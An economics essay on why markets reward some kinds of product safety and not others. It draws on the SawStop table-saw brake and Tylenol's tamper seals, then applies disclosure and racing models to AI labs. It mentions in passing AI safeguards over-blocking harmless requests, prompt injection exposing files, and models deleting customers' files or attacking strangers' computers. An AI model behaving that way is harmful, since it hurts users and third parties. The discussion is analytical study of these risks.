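About 49,000 Americans a year need medical treatment for table saw injuries, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposed rule *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). About 9% of those injuries are amputations. Unlike smokers, buyers can see the danger. Makers argued that carelessness caused the accidents and that users needed education rather than a different saw.

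In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a table saw brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. A finger absorbs part of the signal, a sensor detects the change, and a spring drives an aluminum wedge between the teeth. The blade stops in about three thousandths of a second and drops below the table. Gass demonstrated this at trade fairs with a hot dog, which was left with a small nick. Buyers could watch the safety feature work before they paid for it.

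Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013) recounts how Gass tried to license the brake to the big saw makers. He recalled an executive telling him, "The marketing guys say safety doesn't sell." Ryobi came closest to a deal. In 2002 it sent a signed agreement to pay 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to as much as 8% if the brake became common. Gass returned it to correct a typing error and never got it back. Ryobi's former lawyer said that SawStop, Gass's company, had asked for too much.

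The makers also feared that a safer saw would make their existing saws look defective in court. A Bosch memo from April 2002 warned that the technology would create "a new and significant liability concern". A company could previously tell a jury that everyone knows a saw cuts fingers, but once a brake existed, an injured user could ask why the saw didn't have one.

In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer who had sued Ryobi after he was injured while working without a blade guard. By 2013 injured users had filed about 150 such suits, and makers had settled about 70. Only two others had gone to trial. Ryobi won one, and the other was settled after a hung jury. Despite the suits, the major makers did not license the brake.

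SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004 and had sold about 40,000 by 2013. Americans bought about 500,000 table saws a year, so SawStop's share over that period was roughly 1%. The table gives the Commission's 2023 figures for the three main types. Bench saws are portable and account for 79% of sales, contractor saws are larger, and cabinet saws are the heaviest. The last two columns show how much the proposed rule would raise prices and how much the brake would save in injury costs over a saw's life if it prevented 90% of them.

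| Type of saw | Usual price | SawStop's price | Expected price rise | Injury cost saved per saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $139–$1,399 | $900–$1,799 | $285–$700 | $3,153 |
| Contractor | $599–$1,999 | $1,999–$2,398 | $450–$1,000 | $5,175 |
| Cabinet | $1,399–$4,999 | $2,899–$5,949 | $450–$1,000 | $11,579 |

On these figures, the brake is worth far more than it costs. A bench saw's brake would save roughly $980 even without counting pain and suffering, which is more than the largest expected price rise. Pain and suffering make up 69% of the injury costs, and a skeptic might reject the Commission's estimate of them because it is based on jury awards.

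Most buyers still chose a cheaper saw. Some may underestimate the danger, while others use a saw only a few weekends a year and face much less risk than average. Insurers and employers also pay part of the cost of an injury. Gerald Wheeler, who ran a wood shop in Arkansas, had more reason to buy because accidents had maimed two of his employees, leaving him with $95,000 in medical bills and doubling his insurance rates for workplace injuries. He bought two of the first SawStop saws, and in 2006 one saved his foreman's thumb.

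SawStop's sales were too small to change the national injury figures. Emergency rooms treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. Saw makers added better removable guards during that time, but many users took them off.

SawStop's patents also kept safer saws off the market. In January 2017, a US trade agency barred Bosch from importing a saw with its own finger-saving system because the saw infringed two SawStop patents. ToolGuyd's *Companies allege SawStop refused to license safety tech* reports Stanley Black & Decker's allegation that SawStop refused licenses to Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009 because it feared losing sales. If so, SawStop and the big makers each had a reason to keep the brake out of most saws. Patents made it profitable for Gass to develop the brake, but they also helped keep it expensive.

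SawStop's founders petitioned for a federal rule in 2003. The Commission started work on one in 2011, proposed it in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Under the revised proposal, a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a test finger moving at one meter per second. The Commission expected net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, but acknowledged that the cheapest saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more.

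Opponents said the rule would give SawStop a monopoly. In February 2024 the company offered to give up one patent once a rule took effect. Two commissioners replied in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024) that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had just sued Felder, a manufacturer with a competing system. Most of the patents have expired, according to ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule*, so the objection should weaken over time.

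The Commission withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, and said in the Federal Register (2025) that any future rule would need a new proposal. In a CPSC statement, Peter Feldman, by then the acting chairman, objected to rules that "diminish consumer choice" or favor foreign competitors (SawStop has had a German owner since 2017).

Wet wood or metal can set off a table saw's finger-detecting brake, and the owner then usually has to replace the blade and the brake cartridge. AI safeguards can similarly block harmless requests. But a saw maker can show in seconds that the brake works by pushing a hot dog into the blade, and no lab can demonstrate alignment with such a simple test.

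### Tylenol and the sealed bottle

In the fall of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol. Few nonprescription medicines then had a seal that would reveal tampering, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence*. Most shoppers had never had a reason to check for poison, and they couldn't tell a poisoned bottle from a safe one.

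Tylenol provided 17% of Johnson & Johnson's net income in 1981, according to Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024). Stores removed about 31 million bottles, worth over $100 million at retail prices. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (2009) estimates that the company lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Shares in other drug companies fell too.

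Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) reports that Tylenol's market share fell from 37% to 7% after the poisoning murders and was back to 30%, about four-fifths of its former level, a year later. The low point overstates the loss of trust, because people couldn't buy bottles that were no longer on the shelves.

Johnson & Johnson promised "triple-sealed tamper-resistant packaging" and had the new bottles in stores by the fifth week after the deaths. The seal let shoppers check whether a bottle had been opened before they bought it. But the company also set up a hotline, gave away millions of products and spent more than $100 million on a public relations campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. The company had not caused the poisonings, and it won praise for its quick response. We therefore can't tell from the sales figures how much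 of the recovery came from the seal.

The seal did not set Tylenol apart for long. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced packaging requirements on November 5, 1982, and gave suppliers of capsules and liquid medicines three months to comply. Freedonia Group's *40th Anniversary of the Tylenol Murders* says they all met the deadline. Tylenol was therefore still winning back customers months after its rivals had sealed their bottles too, so although the seal removed a reason to avoid Tylenol, it gave shoppers little reason to prefer it.

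Drug makers accepted the new packaging far faster than saw makers accepted the brake. Drug makers could choose among glued boxes, shrink-wrapped necks and foil seals, so no single company controlled the technology. They also shared an interest in stopping a fear that could spread to every medicine on the shelf.

Congress made tampering with consumer products a federal crime in 1983. Seals made tampering harder but not impossible. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling nonprescription medicines in capsules.

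A serious AI incident could similarly lead customers and governments to demand the same protection from every lab. But customers can't see whether someone has tampered with a model the way shoppers can see a broken seal.

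## Which kinds of safety a market pays for

The seal on a medicine bottle protects the buyer and is easy to check. Most kinds of AI safety lack at least one of these advantages. To predict which kinds customers will pay for, it helps to ask who suffers the harm, who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and who keeps the gain from making it safer.

### Who suffers the harm

Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $2 per customer. It prevents $1 of expected harm to the customer and $5 to other people. (Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability, so $1 could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000.) The safeguard is worth having, because it prevents $6 of harm for $2. But an informed customer who cares only about their own losses won't pay more than $1 for it. If the lab adds the safeguard and raises its price by $2, customers are $1 better off with a rival that leaves it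 out.

Suppose the two harms are reversed, so that the safeguard prevents $5 of harm to the customer and $1 to others. The cost and total benefit are the same as before, but each customer has a net gain of $3. A lab that leaves the safeguard out will lose customers. When labs include it, other people also get $1 of protection without paying.

The first safeguard fails if customers care about harm to others less than a fifth as much as harm to themselves. At exactly a fifth, it is worth $2 to them ($1 + 0.2 × $5) and breaks even. A law that made customers pay for a fifth of the harm to others would have the same effect as caring that much. A lab can also build protection for strangers into something that customers want anyway. Anthropic's monitoring for businesses, for example, checks for stolen passwords as well as serious misuse.

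### Who can tell

Suppose four sellers offer products that look alike but would be worth $40, $30, $20 and $10 to a buyer who knew their quality. Each seller knows the quality of its own product and can prove it for free. Buyers know the four values but not which product has which, so at first they will pay the average, $25, for any of the products.

The seller with the best product proves its quality and charges $40. The other three products are worth $20 on average, so the $30 seller does better by disclosing too. The remaining two are then worth $15 on average, so the $20 seller also discloses. The last seller can stay silent, but buyers now know that its product is worth $10. Economists call this process unraveling.

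Unraveling can happen even with a single seller. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who truthfully labels a box "at least six apples". A rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who can hide facts but can't lie. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything. If AI worked this way, labs would publish their safety results without a law requiring it, because customers would assume the worst about any lab that didn't.

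The argument depends on buyers being able to verify what sellers tell them. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but Grossman points out that a patient can't easily check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because "best" is too vague. An AI lab's claim to have the "most aligned" model has the same problem. If nobody can check, the seller of a $10 product can also claim it is worth $40, so buyers ignore all such claims and keep paying $25. A seller that spends more than $25 to make the best product will lower its quality or leave the market.

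A warranty can sometimes replace proof of quality. Buyers may not be able to judge how well a company built a car, but they can see when it breaks down, so the company can promise to pay for breakdowns. A lab could promise to compensate customers if a prompt injection exposes their files. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, and the chance of a leak also depends on how much access the customer gives the model. A warranty for customers also wouldn't compensate a stranger whose computer the model attacks.

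Unraveling also fails if buyers ignore disclosures, because no seller then gains by making one. It stops partway if buyers read disclosures but infer nothing from silence. They keep paying $25 to any silent seller, so the $40 and $30 sellers disclose, while the $20 and $10 sellers stay silent and earn $5 and $15 more than their products are worth.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found similar behavior in an experiment. Players who held private information disclosed it only when it was favorable. Many of the players they were informing weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and AI customers get little such feedback about alignment.

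Even skeptical buyers learn less when they have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. OpenAI's September launch post, which gave the honeypot score but no prompt-injection results, fits this pattern.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews other reasons why sellers stay silent. One is the cost of proof. If proving quality cost $6 in the example, the $40 and $30 sellers would still disclose. The $20 seller would stay silent, because it would keep only $14 after paying for proof and could get $15 without it. Sellers also can't disclose quality they don't know, and labs only partly know how their models behave. An industry may also prefer that nobody discloses, as cigarette makers did, because the facts would put customers off every brand.

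Mandatory disclosure solves some of these problems but can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. An AI lab under the same obligation could run fewer tests for dangerous behavior, unless the law also required the tests.

Unraveling also assumes that buyers will pay more for any improvement in quality. A lab could prove that its safeguards protect strangers best and still gain no customers, because the benefit goes to someone else. Better information therefore does little to sell the $2 safeguard that prevents only $1 of harm to its buyer.

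### Who keeps the gain

Even when customers benefit from safety and can recognize it, the company that pays for it may not earn enough in return. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines this problem with a model of one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

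*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents with one unit of safety-training data, *n* is the effective amount of that data, and *β* is a positive number that determines how quickly accidents fall as *n* grows. Suppose *a* is $100, *b* is $8 and *β* is 0.5. One unit of data gives a cost of $108, four units give $104, and sixteen give $102. Each quadrupling of the data halves the remaining cost of accidents, so each further dollar saved takes more data than the last.

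Both the provider and the firms can add to *n*. The provider's training helps every firm, though its data may be less relevant to each firm's work, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
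4. The firms compete by deciding how much to produce.

The provider pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, and the fees give it only part of the benefit. Suppose $1 million of extra safety training would save ten firms $150,000 each, or $1.5 million in total, and that the firms don't compete with one another. If the provider can capture half of that saving through higher fees, it gets $750,000 and loses $250,000. It therefore won't invest, even though investing would leave the provider and the firms $500,000 better off in total. The firms could afford to cover the provider's loss, but each negotiates separately and only over its own fee.

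Competition among the firms can work in the opposite direction. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit. That also makes them willing to pay the provider more for a safer model. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest. But competition also reduces the firms' profits and so their reason to invest, which means fiercer competition can reduce safety overall.

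In the model, a provider also invests more in safety when firms pay a subscription than when they pay by the token, as labs' API customers do. In a brief extension, Tsoy argues that competition among providers would lower fees but leave investment in safety unchanged, as long as switching is costly. Splitting existing liability differently between the provider and the firms would also change only the fees.

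Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice or offensive replies, but not catastrophes. Its formula suits accidents that are common enough for their cost to fall predictably with more training. Harm to strangers affects a firm's investment in safety only if it costs the firm money, through fines or a damaged reputation. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so it doesn't account for the harmless requests that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to a weaker model.

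### When waiting helps a rival

Safety work can also take time, and a less careful rival can win customers in the meantime. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that racing pressures labs to release systems before testing them adequately. A lab that wants to wait may launch early because it expects its rival to.

Suppose two labs would each earn $10 billion if both finished their safety tests. A lab that launches early takes $3 billion from a rival that waits. But each early launch risks an accident that would scare customers away from both labs, at an expected cost of $2 billion to each. The table shows what one lab earns in each case.

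| | Rival waits | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Lab launches early | $11 billion | $6 billion |

The lab earns $1 billion more by launching early, whatever its rival does. Its rival faces the same choice, so both launch early and earn $6 billion instead of $10 billion.

Labs' shared interest in avoiding accidents, which is the usual reply, does not stop either lab in the example from launching early. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Similarly, in Taiwan, a crash at one airline also reduced traffic on the others. The example already includes this shared damage, but each lab compares the $3 billion it can take from its rival with its own $2 billion loss and ignores the $2 billion loss it imposes on the other lab.

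A larger shared loss would change the result. If each early launch cost both labs $4 billion, a lab would earn $1 billion less by launching early than by waiting, whatever its rival did. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar finding by the economists Fudenberg and Koh. In their model, labs keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, probably because a lab can't tell whether its rival is waiting.

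A lab's reasons to race also depend on whether it is ahead or behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a repeated race in which risky choices speed up progress, but the risk accumulates. As its title indicates, falling behind leads to less safe development. If labs behave the same way, a company may be most tempted to cut corners just after a competitor overtakes it.

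A common standard could make waiting worthwhile even with the smaller accident cost. In the example, any penalty above $1 billion for launching early would be enough. Industries have created such standards before. Dranove and Jin describe how American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 to test electrical devices, and how that bureau became Underwriters Laboratories. They also note that industry standards can stop careless companies from benefiting from a good reputation others earned.

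*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that labs test one another's models, share incident reports and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some labs already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But competition law could discourage closer cooperation, since an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel restricting supply. Felstead wants the US government to say clearly which kinds of safety cooperation are legal.

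Labs would also have to agree on which dangers the standard should cover. Trout expects competition to make labs invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that they neglect research into possible catastrophes. A standard that labs write for themselves could also neglect catastrophes, because labs share an interest only in preventing damage that would cost the industry money.

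### What to expect for each kind of safety

The table applies the three questions to the five kinds of safety. It assumes that customers act in their own interests and that no new law or liability changes what they or the labs have to pay.

| Kind of safety | Who suffers the harm | Who can tell | Who keeps the gain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Mainly the buyer | Users who check the work | The lab, if customers stay or pay more; business customers keep part | Rewarded; can set a lab apart |
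| Security and privacy | The buyer and the people whose records it holds | Outside testers for prompt injection; almost nobody for deletion of data | The lab, through contracts it could not otherwise win | Rewarded, mostly as an entry requirement |
| Protection of vulnerable users | The user, who may not be the one paying; sometimes others | Parents for age settings; few people for behavior in a crisis | The lab, mainly by avoiding lawsuits and scandals | Weakly rewarded, and more for visible controls |
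| Safeguards against misuse | Mostly strangers | Buyers notice blocked requests but not prevented attacks | Mostly the public; rival labs also benefit | Not rewarded; penalized when they block honest work |
| Alignment | The buyer in everyday mishaps; anyone in a catastrophe | Buyers and testers for common failures; almost nobody for rare ones | The lab for everyday improvements; mostly the public for preventing catastrophes | Rewarded for everyday behavior only |

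Where buyers can compare security scores, as they can for prompt injection, better security could help a lab win a contract, not only qualify for it. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts would have reason to pay for a lower rate of successful attacks.

The prediction for alignment depends on whether the training that stops a model from deleting a customer's files also makes it less likely to attack a stranger's computer. If it does, customers who pay for better everyday behavior are also paying for some protection against catastrophes, much as buyers of the second $2 safeguard protect strangers without meaning to. But if labs can fix the common failures without affecting the rare ones, customers will pay only to fix the common ones. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's honeypot score is partly about whether OpenAI has reduced both kinds of failure or only the common kind.
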